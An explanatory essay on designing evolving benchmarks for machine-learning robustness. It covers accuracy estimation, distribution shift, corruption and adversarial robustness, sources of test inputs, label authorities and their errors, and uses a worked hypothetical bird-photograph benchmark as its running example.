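# Designing evolving benchmarks to measure the robustness of machine learning models

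## What a benchmark measures and what robustness means

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of test inputs with agreed answers and a rule for scoring a model's outputs against them. A model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples, called training data, instead of rules written by a programmer. Developers run the model on the test inputs and report the share it gets right as its accuracy. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), an assessment of 24 AI benchmarks, also requires in its definition that a community of researchers has adopted the dataset and metric as its shared way of comparing methods.

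To build a benchmark, researchers split data into a training part and a test part, allow any use of the training part, and rank models on the test part. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt's essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, dates this method to the late 1950s. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) distinguishes the task, which is a skill, from the benchmark, which is one concrete dataset and metric that stand in for the skill. For example, the task might be naming the bird in a photograph, and the benchmark might use two thousand particular photographs labeled with species names. Bowman and Dahl point out that no general method can prove that a benchmark faithfully measures its task.

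### Accuracy as an estimate

Let f be the classifier and D the population of photographs that people might give it. Its developers want to know P[f(x) = y], the probability that the classifier's answer for a photograph x drawn from D matches the correct species y. Nobody can compute this probability, since most of those photographs do not exist yet, but accuracy on a test set estimates it. For a finished classifier, the *Generalization* chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning describes this as just the problem of estimating a mean. If the true accuracy is p and the test set holds n independently drawn items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy and 2,000 photographs, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 1.3 points either side of the score.

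The formula holds only under certain conditions. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists the statistical ones: the items must be independent draws from one distribution, or at least a representative sample of a population; the test set must be independent of the models being tested; and the test set must be large enough. Designers often fail to meet the first condition. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items were easy to get. Few designers check the consequences. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that statistical testing was rare.

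Even with a well-drawn sample, a single accuracy figure can estimate two different quantities. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed questions in the set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider confidence interval because it accounts for chance in which questions were included. NIST's announcement, *New Report* (2026), illustrates this with results from GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

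Generalized accuracy is the more useful of the two, but it still covers only questions like those in the set. The 1.3 points in the bird example describe how far the score might move if someone drew another 2,000 photographs from the same population, and they don't account for a change in population.

### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the population of inputs used for training or earlier testing and the one the model now receives. Statisticians distinguish several kinds. For a model that identifies birds in photographs, covariate shift occurs when photographers buy new phones, so the images look different but the correct label for each bird stays the same. Label shift occurs when winter visitors arrive, so some species become more common and others vanish. Concept shift occurs when ornithologists split one species into two, which changes the correct answer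 for some existing photographs. Concept shift is difficult for a benchmark to handle because a model can lose accuracy even if it still distinguishes birds by appearance as well as before.

Developers most often encounter distribution shift when they release a model. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) distinguishes the laboratory test distribution from the real-world distribution after deployment, and treats a method as robust only if its error stays low both within the original distribution and outside it. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use, but defines robustness more broadly, as maintaining performance across a variety of circumstances, including unplanned uses. A test set can therefore represent expected use and still measure little of this broader robustness.

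### Three senses of robustness

Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the inputs differ from those it was trained or first tested on. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, tie the word to *specified* changes in the input and to an acceptable loss of accuracy. A model that handles fog well may fail on juvenile gulls, so calling it "robust" conveys very little without specifying which changes it is robust to.

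Papers differ in how they divide robustness into types. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), on robustness assessment under the EU AI Act, describes the usual division into adversarial and natural robustness and includes noise under natural robustness. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) treats noisy and distorted inputs as a separate category. Three senses of robustness are worth distinguishing.

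Robustness to natural change is a model's ability to stay accurate when a change in the world or in how data is collected changes its inputs. To measure it, we compare P[f(x) = y], the probability of a correct prediction, on photographs drawn from the original population D and from the new population D′.

Robustness to random corruption is a model's ability to handle damage, such as noise, blur or snow, that occurs independently of the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines it as the average of P[f(c(x)) = y], the probability that the model f correctly classifies an input x after corruption c, over corruptions drawn at their approximate real-world frequencies. The paper's test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the validation photographs of ImageNet, a standard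 image-recognition dataset.

Adversarial robustness is the lowest value of P[f(x + δ) = y] that an attacker can produce by choosing a change δ within a small budget b, whereas corruption robustness is an average.

A model's worst performance over a set of changes can never exceed its average over the same set, so adversarial robustness guarantees a lower bound on performance under milder changes. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) makes this argument in detail. The guarantee covers only the changes available to the adversary. Fog, for example, falls outside a set of tiny adjustments to each pixel, and the same survey acknowledges that for most common corruptions, nobody had a proper mathematical description of the set of plausible changes.

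The link is weaker still for natural change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) compared the accuracy that models lost to corruptions and to attacks with their effective robustness, which is their accuracy on naturally shifted images beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicted. The eight correlations ranged from −0.26 to 0.61. The paper describes the measures as largely uncorrelated, which slightly overstates the result, since two of the values were above 0.5. Still, a classifier's score on artificial noise was a poor guide to how well it would perform on a new collection of photographs.

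A second ambiguity, common to all three senses, is whether a robust model is one that scores high after the change or one whose score drops little. Hendrycks and Dietterich's results on the image classifiers of the 2010s show that the two definitions can lead to different conclusions. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, error on clean images fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, or to 55% of its old value. Error on corrupted images, measured relative to AlexNet's and averaged over the 15 corruption types, fell only to 77%. ResNet-50 was clearly better on corrupted images, but when Hendrycks and Dietterich measured how much error the corruptions added, they found almost no progress and perhaps a slight decline.

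### Why a fixed test set falls short

A static test set, which stays the same after publication, can give misleading results for three reasons. First, it samples one population, at one time and from one source, so a model's accuracy on it may differ greatly from the same model's accuracy on another population. Second, developers tune their models to it because it is public. Hardt observes that statistical theory would have locked test sets in a vault, but practitioners put them on the internet. Third, its items leak into training data, which inflates scores. To prevent such leaks, a NIST evaluation programme launched in July 2026 keeps its test data out of developers' reach, as PYMNTS reported in *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

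Keeping a test set secret helps limit tuning to it and leakage, but the test set still samples a single population, which is its main defect for measuring robustness. An evolving benchmark remedies this by producing a series of test sets according to a stated rule.

### Writing the benchmark down

To produce a series of test sets, designers need a benchmark specification, which is a procedure that somebody else could run next year to get the same kind of test set. It states the source of inputs, the annotation authority (the person, group, procedure or program whose answer counts as correct), the inclusion criteria for candidate examples, and the size of the test set. An evolving benchmark also needs an update rule, which sets when and how the next version is made. A benchmark version is one test set produced from the specification, at one date or from one random draw.

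Liu, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) made an earlier attempt to make such choices explicit. In *ECBD*, they adapted a framework for school examinations into Evidence-Centered Benchmark Design. Designers first state who will use the benchmark and for what. They then work through five modules: the capability they want to measure, the pool of test items, the way each model is set up to answer (such as the wording of a prompt), the selection of items from the pool, and the conversion of responses into scores. For each module, they must describe their choices, justify them, and support the justification with evidence. A 20-question worksheet guides them through the process.

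Liu and colleagues applied the worksheet to three language benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the papers introducing them described much more than they justified. HELM's designers capped each dataset at 1,000 test items, but their paper did not explain exactly how they picked the items. BoolQ's paper mentioned a test portion but not how items were assigned to it. Three benchmarks are a small sample, and Liu and colleagues read only these papers, so some of the missing reasons may exist elsewhere. Still, the benchmarks were prominent, and an outsider with only the papers could not have drawn a second test set in the same way.

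The specification used here is narrower than ECBD in most respects, since it takes the capability as given and concentrates on what someone needs to make the next version. It adds an annotation authority, which has no module of its own in ECBD although a change of annotators can move every score. It also adds an update rule for benchmarks that create new test items over time, which Liu and colleagues did not analyse. Reuel and colleagues note that such benchmarks may resist saturation and contamination better than static ones, but their results are harder to compare. A written update rule makes comparison somewhat easier, because a reader can at least check that two scores came from the same procedure.

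### A running example: the bird benchmark

In an invented specification, a classifier receives one photograph and must return one name from a list of 200 bird species that occur regularly in a northern country.

| Choice | The bird benchmark |
|---|---|
| Source of inputs | Photographs that members of the public uploaded to a national wildlife-recording website during the quarter, taken in random order |
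| Annotation authority | Three experienced birdwatchers, who each name the species without seeing the others' answers, the uploader's or any model's; the name that at least two of them give is correct. Names follow one fixed edition of the national checklist |
| Inclusion criteria | The photograph shows wild birds of a single species on the list; at least two annotators agree; no earlier version contains the photograph; each uploader contributes at most one photograph per version. Whether any model gets it right plays no part |
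| Size | 2,000 photographs that meet the criteria |
| Update rule | At the start of January, April, July and October, the organisers build a new version from the uploads of the quarter just ended, leaving the other four choices unchanged. They publish photographs and answers only after scoring the models |

Each line affects what the accuracy measures. The checklist edition stays fixed, so no model's score falls when ornithologists split a species. Each uploader contributes one photograph, so a photographer with 900 uploads counts no more than a beginner with one. This keeps the items closer to independent but also tilts the sample towards beginners. The benchmark excludes photographs on which all three annotators disagree, which probably removes many of the most blurred ones. It also covers only what people choose to upload. An unattended camera at a remote nest would produce a different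 population of photographs, and these scores are weak evidence of accuracy on it.

### Many versions instead of one

The central proposal is to treat each version as one draw from the range of tests a model might face, and to judge the model by its accuracies over many draws. Here are the accuracies, in percent, of two imaginary classifiers over two years of the bird benchmark.

| Classifier | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
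|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 91 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 91 |
| B | 96 | 95 | 84 | 95 | 96 | 95 | 83 | 96 |

A team that published the first version as a static test set would conclude that B is better by five points. B also has the higher average over the two years, 92.5% against 91%. But A never falls below 90%, and its small changes are about what sampling noise alone would produce with 2,000 photographs. B's late-summer drops of 11 to 13 points are far too large to be noise, and perhaps occur because its training data held few juveniles or moulting adults. The better choice depends on the use. Someone sorting holiday pictures might choose B, but a conservation agency counting fledglings should not. The spread of accuracies, which a later section defines formally, shows this trade-off.

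A static test set has often been enough to show which method is better, which is a reasonable argument against building an evolving benchmark. Hardt reports that rankings of image classifiers have carried over well from one dataset to another, even to a dataset that researchers built to resemble ImageNet only in size. The accuracy itself did not carry over, so a ranking is not enough for an agency that needs at least 90% accuracy in August. Hardt also finds that the earlier stability of rankings does not extend to the multi-task benchmarks now common for language models.

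Bowman and Dahl raise a different objection. They want researchers to repair static benchmarks with better data, more reliable labels and larger test sets, and they sharply criticize replacing them with examples collected because some current model fails on them. That criticism doesn't apply to the bird benchmark, whose examples are chosen without regard to model errors. Their repairs would also improve any single version of it. But they aim for robust performance *within* a domain, and even a perfectly built test set from January would contain no fledglings.

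Quarterly versions are not independent draws, however, because seasons recur. Two random samples from the same quarter differ only by chance, while samples from different quarters also differ because of whatever changed in the world. Eight versions of the bird benchmark contain 16,000 photographs but cover only two late summers, so the case against B rests on two observations of that season.

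## Choosing the source of test inputs

A benchmark specification begins with the source of its inputs. Survey statisticians use the term sampling frame for the list or procedure from which they draw a sample. The bird benchmark's frame is every photograph the public uploaded to one website during one quarter. A frame is almost always narrower than the population people care about. Many swifts fly over the country without being photographed, so no sample from the website will contain them.

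Designers have to write the frame down, because a description of the inputs is not enough to reproduce them. Suppose the organisers had specified only "2,000 photographs of wild birds". A second team could collect these from an image search, a publisher's archive or the cameras at a nature reserve, and the same classifier would probably get a different score on each. Without a frame, nobody would know which population a score describes, so the confidence interval calculated earlier for 2,000 photographs, 1.3 points either side, would apply to the accuracy on an unknown population.

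### Two frames for the bird benchmark

A conservation agency might care less about the website than about its own camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a photograph when they detect heat or movement. Here is the website compared with a hypothetical frame of 150 camera traps placed at random points on the national map.

| | Hobbyist website | Field cameras |
|---|---|---|
| What enters the frame | Whatever a person thought worth uploading | Whatever moves in front of a fixed lens |
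| Common | Colourful, rare and tame birds; places near towns | Ground-feeding birds; individuals that live near a camera |
| Scarce | Dull or distant birds; anything at night | Swifts and other birds that seldom come near the ground |
| Limit on repeats | One photograph per uploader per version | One photograph per camera per day |

The limit on repeats matters even more for the cameras, since one blackbird feeding for ten minutes could trigger dozens of nearly identical pictures.

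Now suppose that a classifier's accuracy depends only on the kind of photograph, and that the two frames contain these kinds in different proportions.

| Kind of photograph | Classifier's accuracy | Share on website | Share from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sharp bird | 97% | 80% | 30% |
| Small or half-hidden bird | 85% | 18% | 40% |
| Blurred or night-time picture | 60% | 2% | 30% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **94.1%** | **81.1%** |

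Each overall figure is the average of the accuracies, weighted by the shares. The classifier scores 13 points lower on the cameras even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph is the same. Both figures are correct, but they measure accuracy on different mixes of photographs. In practice the gap could well be wider, because the camera photographs would also have unfamiliar backgrounds and angles that lower the accuracy within each row.

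Many camera-trap pictures would show no listed bird, only a fox or a waving branch. The bird benchmark's inclusion criteria leave these out, so a classifier that labels an empty clearing "woodcock" is not penalized. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, argues that testers should score the rejection of unknown classes together with accuracy on known ones, since most earlier work measured one kind of robustness at a time and improving one kind can worsen another. An agency that intends to run the classifier unattended should therefore keep such pictures in the benchmark and count "no listed bird" as the correct answer for them.

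### Data from new places and institutions

The most direct way to test a natural change is to collect inputs where the change has already happened. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembled ten such datasets with specialists in each field. Each example is labelled with its domain, such as the camera, hospital, country or user it came from. The paper represents the distribution of inputs as a mixture, P = Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d is that domain's share. The bird table uses the same calculation, with kinds of photograph in place of domains.

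A mixture can change in two ways. In a subpopulation shift, the test contains domains from the training data but in different proportions, and WILDS usually scores the model on its worst domain. In domain generalization, the test domains are new. iWildCam, the dataset closest to the bird benchmark, tests domain generalization. It contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, and the possible labels are 182 animal species. Models train on photographs from more than 200 of the cameras and are tested on photographs from others. Koh and colleagues score them by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one score per species and averages those scores, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

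| Dataset | What is new in the test | Measure | Comparison score | Score under the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Camera traps | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | The hospital that supplied the tissue slides | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| GlobalWheat | Countries where the wheat grows | Average accuracy over photo sessions | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| FMoW | Later years of satellite images | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
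| Py150 | Code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |

These results are dated because they come from models that were standard at the time, such as ResNet for images and DistilBERT for text. The size of each gap depends as much on those models as on the data.

Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense fields are harder for any model, so a low score in a new country could be due to the density of the fields rather than their unfamiliarity. For GlobalWheat, Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second model on a mixture that included the test countries and ran it on test fields from those countries. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the model trained without those countries, so the change of country lowered the score by about 14 points. They could not do this for every dataset. For iWildCam, they compared scores on new cameras with scores on new photographs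 from the training cameras, which is reasonable because they had divided the cameras at random.

Koh and colleagues included a shift in WILDS only if it caused a large drop in the performance of standard models, and they list several realistic shifts that did not. For example, dividing Amazon product reviews by reviewer gave a large enough drop, since the model did much worse on its 10th-percentile user than on average, but dividing them by product category or date gave no appreciable drop. WILDS is therefore good evidence that a change of place or institution *can* cause a large drop, but it is no evidence of how often that happens. To estimate the typical drop, a designer has to choose the new places before seeing any model's score on them.

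The number of places also matters more than the number of examples. Camelyon17 contains 455,954 image patches but only five hospitals, and the test uses one of them. More patches from that hospital would measure the model's accuracy there precisely but provide almost no information about its accuracy at a sixth hospital.

Finally, data from a new place differs in many ways at once. A new hospital can bring different patients, stains and scanners. The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% doesn't show which of these caused it.

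### Inputs collected under controlled variation

To separate the causes of a model's errors, designers can vary chosen conditions at random, as in a laboratory experiment. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) did this in *ObjectNet* by paying crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes. An automated platform told each worker which object to use and assigned a random rotation, background and viewpoint. The dataset records these settings for each photograph, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on, say, upright and overturned chairs.

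ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On the shared classes, image classifiers from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018) did 40–45% worse than on ImageNet. The shared classes were only slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so the choice of objects explains little of the drop. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on ObjectNet, but the gap between their two scores stayed large.

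Barbu and colleagues also took precautions against contamination. They released no training set, and the licence forbids tuning a model on the photographs. Every image has a one-pixel red border so that researchers can search for copies in other datasets. Testers remove the border just before running a model. An evolving benchmark that publishes its old versions could mark its images in the same way.

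The method works only for objects that people can pose. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) describes ObjectNet's objects as movable indoor items that are widely owned and are not very large, very small, fragile or dangerous.

Volunteers can't control a wild bird's orientation or surroundings, so the bird benchmark could use the idea only in part, for example by assigning volunteers random distances and times of day.

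Random settings also make the test images unrepresentative of those a model will process in use. Overturned chairs, for example, are far more common in ObjectNet than in most homes. Accuracy on ObjectNet therefore helps identify the conditions in which a model fails, but it poorly predicts how often the model will fail in use.

Critics have questioned how much of the drop comes from the controlled conditions. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) both object that Barbu and colleagues gave whole cluttered scenes to models trained on pictures of single objects. On this view, a model that answers "table" for a photograph of a teapot on a table may have recognised both. Barbu and colleagues describe their objects as largely centred and unobstructed, which would make the problem smaller. Randomising the three controlled conditions cannot settle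 the dispute, because the clutter came with the workers' homes and was not one of those conditions.

### Changing inputs that already exist

Collecting photographs is slow, but a program can alter existing ones in minutes. ImageNet-C takes this approach, using four groups of corruptions: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each photograph yields 75 altered copies, one for each combination of corruption type and severity, and every copy keeps the original label. Hendrycks and Dietterich published the code, so other teams can apply the same corruptions to new photographs. For the bird benchmark, each quarter's 2,000 photographs would yield 150,000 test images, although the annotators should check that the birds are still recognisable at the highest severity.

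For each corruption c, the score of a classifier f is its error summed over the five severities s, divided by the same sum for the older network AlexNet:

CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps hard corruptions from dominating the average, but the average still hides large differences between corruption types. ResNet-50's error was 57% of AlexNet's on brightness changes but 89% on a blur that imitates frosted glass. The average also gives all 15 types equal weight, although the definition of corruption robustness given earlier weights them by real-world frequency. Birdwatchers, for example, rarely photograph through frosted glass. A designer who knows the intended use should record the weights for it in the specification.

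A companion set, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a photograph gradually tilts, brightens or slides sideways. Its score is the share of steps at which the model's prediction changes, so it can be computed without correct labels. The score measures only consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer throughout a sequence would count as perfectly consistent.

A published list of corruptions tests robustness only to the corruptions on it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on them and cite earlier work in which networks trained on one type of blur did not generalize to others. Artificial fog also leaves the rest of the photograph unchanged, whereas real fog affects which birds come close and who goes out with a camera. Such differences may help explain why, as reported earlier, robustness to artificial changes correlates mostly weakly with robustness to natural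 ones.

### Small perturbations, at random or at worst

Instead of a list of corruptions, designers can set a limit on the size of a change and consider everything within it. They then have to decide whether to judge the model by the worst change or by a random one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both for 229 models on seven image datasets. For an input x with correct answer y, they define probabilistic robustness as

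PR(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y],

where δ is a random change and the radius γ limits its size. To estimate it, testers draw many random changes and count how many leave the answer correct. For the worst case they run attacks, which are programs that search for a damaging change. An attack that fails does not prove that no such change exists, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

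The two measures can differ greatly. The table gives results in percent for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Adversarial training means training on images that an attack has altered.

| Training | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under a strong attack | PR, γ = 0.03 | PR, γ = 0.08 | PR, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0.0 | 97.64 | 76.19 | 47.07 |
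| Adversarial | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 97.89 | 94.85 |

The attack caused the ordinary model to misclassify essentially every image. Yet for about 90% of the images it had classified correctly, the model remained correct under at least 99% of random changes at the smallest radius. The near-zero accuracy under attack is the relevant measure if someone may try to fool the system, but it overstates the risk from something like a dusty lens.

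Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", but their robustness figures cover only images that the model got right before any change, and the adversarially trained model got fewer right. Multiplying each figure by the model's accuracy on unaltered images makes the two models comparable. At radius 0.03, the ordinary model is then correct about 92.6% of the time and the adversarially trained model about 83.5%. At radius 0.08, the figures are 72.3% for the ordinary model and 82.1% for the adversarially trained one. Which model is better therefore depends on the radius, and a specification that omits the radius can't settle the comparison.

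The shape of the noise also affects PR. At radius 0.08, the ordinary model's PR was 76.19% for uniform noise and 61.88% for Gaussian noise. The sampling frame for altered inputs therefore has two parts, the original inputs and the distribution of changes. If the original photographs include no juvenile gulls, the altered ones won't either.

### Inputs that a model generates

Language models can now write test questions. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom et al., 2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo a broad subject, such as economics, and had it propose topics over eight rounds. For each topic, a program retrieved relevant Wikipedia articles, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions and answers from them. Other models then answered the questions without the articles, and GPT-4 Turbo used their accuracies to look for harder topics in the next round. For mathematics, GPT-4 Turbo wrote Python code along with each question,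 and the code's output became the correct answer.

The model that writes the questions needs reference material. When Li and colleagues withheld the economics articles from it, the best model tested answered every question correctly and the median model scored about 95%. When the question writer had the articles, the best model missed about 32% of the questions. A model that writes questions only from memory tends to ask what other strong models also know.

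The main argument for generated inputs is their low cost. One run cost about $15 in computing, while Li and colleagues estimate that an expert-written dataset costs thousands of dollars. Human checkers found errors in about 5% of the answers, ranging from 3% in mathematics to 7.2% in history. New versions are easy to make by changing the random seed, and model accuracies on three versions that GPT-4 Turbo generated this way correlated at 0.96 to 0.98. This suggests that the procedure is consistent, although the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which makes high correlations easier to reach. The high correlations also mean that new questions from one generator on one topic add little variety, so an evolving benchmark could have hundreds of such versions and still test only one kind of change.

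Generated questions may cover only a limited range of topics. For subjects that depend on knowledge, Li and colleagues kept only topics whose Wikipedia article had at least 500,000 views, so the questions cover popular subjects that Wikipedia treats well. A generator is also least dependable where a designer might most want new inputs. Li and colleagues warn that their translated questions are unreliable for languages with little data, because the translating model is weak in those languages too.

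A further worry is that a generator favours models related to it. Li and colleagues checked for this in three ways:

- On questions by GPT-4 Turbo, the top model was Claude 3 Opus, from a rival developer, with GPT-4 Turbo second.
- When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead, the GPT and Claude models kept the same relative order.
- When people wrote questions on the same economics topics, the ranking of models still departed from the usual one, with a novelty score of 0.34 against 0.43 for the generated questions and 0.13 for existing human-written sets. The unusual rankings therefore came largely from the topics.

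This is decent evidence against a large bias, but the gaps between models can change without changing their ranking. The search for hard topics also tested candidate topics on GPT-3.5 Turbo and two Mistral models, so it may have selected topics that were especially hard for those models and hidden some favouritism towards the GPT family. A GPT-4 model marked the answers, and it could have given higher marks to answers phrased like its own.

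The model that wrote the questions had a much clearer effect on the scores themselves. In economics, the best model missed 32% of the questions when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them and 59% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Li and colleagues call the second set slightly better in difficulty, but the difference seems larger than that. The change of writer is a likelier explanation than a difference in topic, because a repeat run with GPT-4 Turbo found a different topic and still gave an error rate of 30%. If the organisers of an evolving benchmark changed the model that writes the questions between two versions, every model tested could appear to have lost a quarter or more of its accuracy.

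Generated images raise a similar problem at the checking stage. *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an image generator to alter ImageNet photographs step by step. After each step, three pretrained models voted on whether the picture still showed the original object, and the program stopped when the vote failed. Accuracy fell from 76.26% to 30.59% for ResNet-50 and from 81.67% to 54.93% for Swin, a newer design. The program steered each picture towards the tested model's mistakes, so the two models were tested on different images, and the drops are probably larger than random alterations would cause. The vote also excludes any picture that the three voting models cannot recognise, even if a person could, so the test cannot reveal weaknesses that the tested model shares with them.

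Li and colleagues suggest pooling questions from several generators so that no model family has an advantage. For an evolving benchmark, the specification should also name the exact generator, its instructions and its reference material. The organisers should keep all three fixed or run the old and new generators side by side for at least one version. Including human-collected inputs in every version would give them a further check, since a model that does well only on the generated inputs has probably learned something about the generator.

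## Deciding who or what determines the correct answer

Once the organisers of a benchmark have collected the inputs, the annotation authority must supply the answers, which count as correct even when they are wrong. In the bird benchmark, two of the three birdwatchers may well agree on the wrong species of gull. Such errors, together with unresolved disagreements, make up a benchmark's label noise.

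### How wrong answers change a score

Suppose that 6% of the bird benchmark's answers are wrong, that these errors are independent of the classifier's, and that the classifier never gives the same wrong answer as the annotators. The classifier then gets credit only when both it and the annotators are right. One that correctly names 95% of the birds scores 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3%, and a perfect one scores 94%.

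In practice a classifier may share the annotators' errors, especially if it learned from labels that similar people produced. Let e be the share of wrong answers in the benchmark, a the classifier's accuracy on correctly labelled photographs, and m the share of the annotators' errors that it reproduces. Then

score = a(1 − e) + me.

| Classifier | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 94.0% |
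| Right on 95%, never matches a wrong answer | 95% | 89.3% |
| Right on 95% of correctly labelled photographs, copies every annotator error | 89.3% | 95.3% |

The third classifier misnames every bird that the annotators misnamed, yet it outscores the perfect one. If m is zero, the organisers can recover the true accuracy by dividing the score by 1 − e. Otherwise they need to know m, which they can't learn from the score.

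*Evaluation Sovereignty in Metadata-Driven Classification* (Vasquez, 2026) reports an extreme case from tests of programs that assign subject labels to scientific documents. Micro-F1, a pooled version of the F1 score described earlier, was about 0.54 when the answers came from the same operational process as the training labels. For fine-grained subjects, it fell to about 0.03 against independently verified answers. The programs still ranked the right subjects fairly high, so they had learned something. A drop that large probably reflects different labelling conventions as well as errors.

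A rise in label noise can also look like a loss of robustness. If e rises from 6% to 10% in a quarter with many young birds, the 95% classifier's score falls from 89.3% to 85.5%, even if it identifies young birds as accurately as other birds. Keeping the label error rate stable is therefore as important for an evolving benchmark as keeping it low.

### Comparing the authorities

| Authority | Cost | Typical error | Can later versions use it unchanged? |
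|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of crowd workers | Low per vote, multiplied by the number of votes | Mistakes that most people make | Only roughly: the instructions can stay the same, but the workers change |
| Trained experts | High, including months of training | Gaps in knowledge, and conventions that the panel shares | Partly: a written guide helps, but experts learn and leave |
| Set of acceptable answers | Higher still, since someone must check every candidate answer | Correct answers missing from the set | The rule carries over, but new models give answers nobody has checked |
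| Executable test | Cheap to run, expensive to write well | Rejects correct solutions or passes incomplete ones | Yes for old items in a frozen software environment; new items need new tests |
| Later real-world outcome | Often low, but with a long wait | Missing outcomes, which are rarely missing at random | Usually, if the way of recording outcomes stays the same |
| Model acting as judge | Very low | Biases towards a position or style; weakness on unfamiliar material | Only while the exact model remains available, and its accuracy can still change with the inputs |

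A set of acceptable answers still needs someone to compile it, so designers combine it with another authority.

Majority voting reduces errors that voters make independently. If each of three voters is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 89.6% of the time. But if voters must choose between two species and the photograph looks more like the wrong one, perhaps only 40% would choose correctly, and a majority of three would then be right just 35% of the time. Adding more voters would lower accuracy further, but an expert who knows the wing patterns would help.

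A later outcome does not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph. Ringers might catch a few of the photographed birds and measure them or test a feather's DNA. A classifier scored against those results would gain nothing by copying the birdwatchers' mistakes. However, ringers catch only some species, and their results could arrive months after the organisers needed to score the version. Outcomes are also missing in lending, since a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

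### Trained experts and several acceptable labels

Crowd workers supplied ImageNet's original labels, and each photograph had one official label. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) judged the answers themselves and allowed a photograph to have more than one correct label. They collected every answer that 72 models gave for 40,683 photographs, about half from ImageNet's validation set and half from ImageNet-V2, a replication that another team built by closely following the original procedure. Three of the researchers then spent three months marking 182,597 distinct answers as correct or incorrect.

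In one study, 18.2% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one correct label. Some contain several objects, such as one with a groom and a gown in the foreground whose official label is "picket fence". In others the classes overlap. An African elephant with tusks, for example, is also a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with visible tusks. A few are unclear, like a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea. Accepting all the correct labels raised the models' accuracy by a median of 8.9 points but changed their ranking very little.

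Next, five of the researchers took the test themselves. They practised on other ImageNet photographs, wrote a guide to 431 of the 1,000 classes, and consulted a dog-show judge about difficult breeds. Each then labelled the same 2,000 photographs, half from each test set, in shuffled order. This took a median of 36 hours. Here are their accuracies and those of three models, in percent.

| Participant | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Gap in points |
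|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 |
| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 |

(The gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies.) Each person's accuracy changed by less than a point from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, so the new photographs were not noticeably harder for people. The models lost 5 to 8 points, and FixRes lost almost six despite having been trained on a billion Instagram pictures. Poorer labels in ImageNet-V2 are unlikely to explain the drop, since the same experts had checked both sets.

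These models date from 2020 and earlier, so their gaps don't represent current models. The human result is still useful because it shows that a small gap was possible on these photographs.

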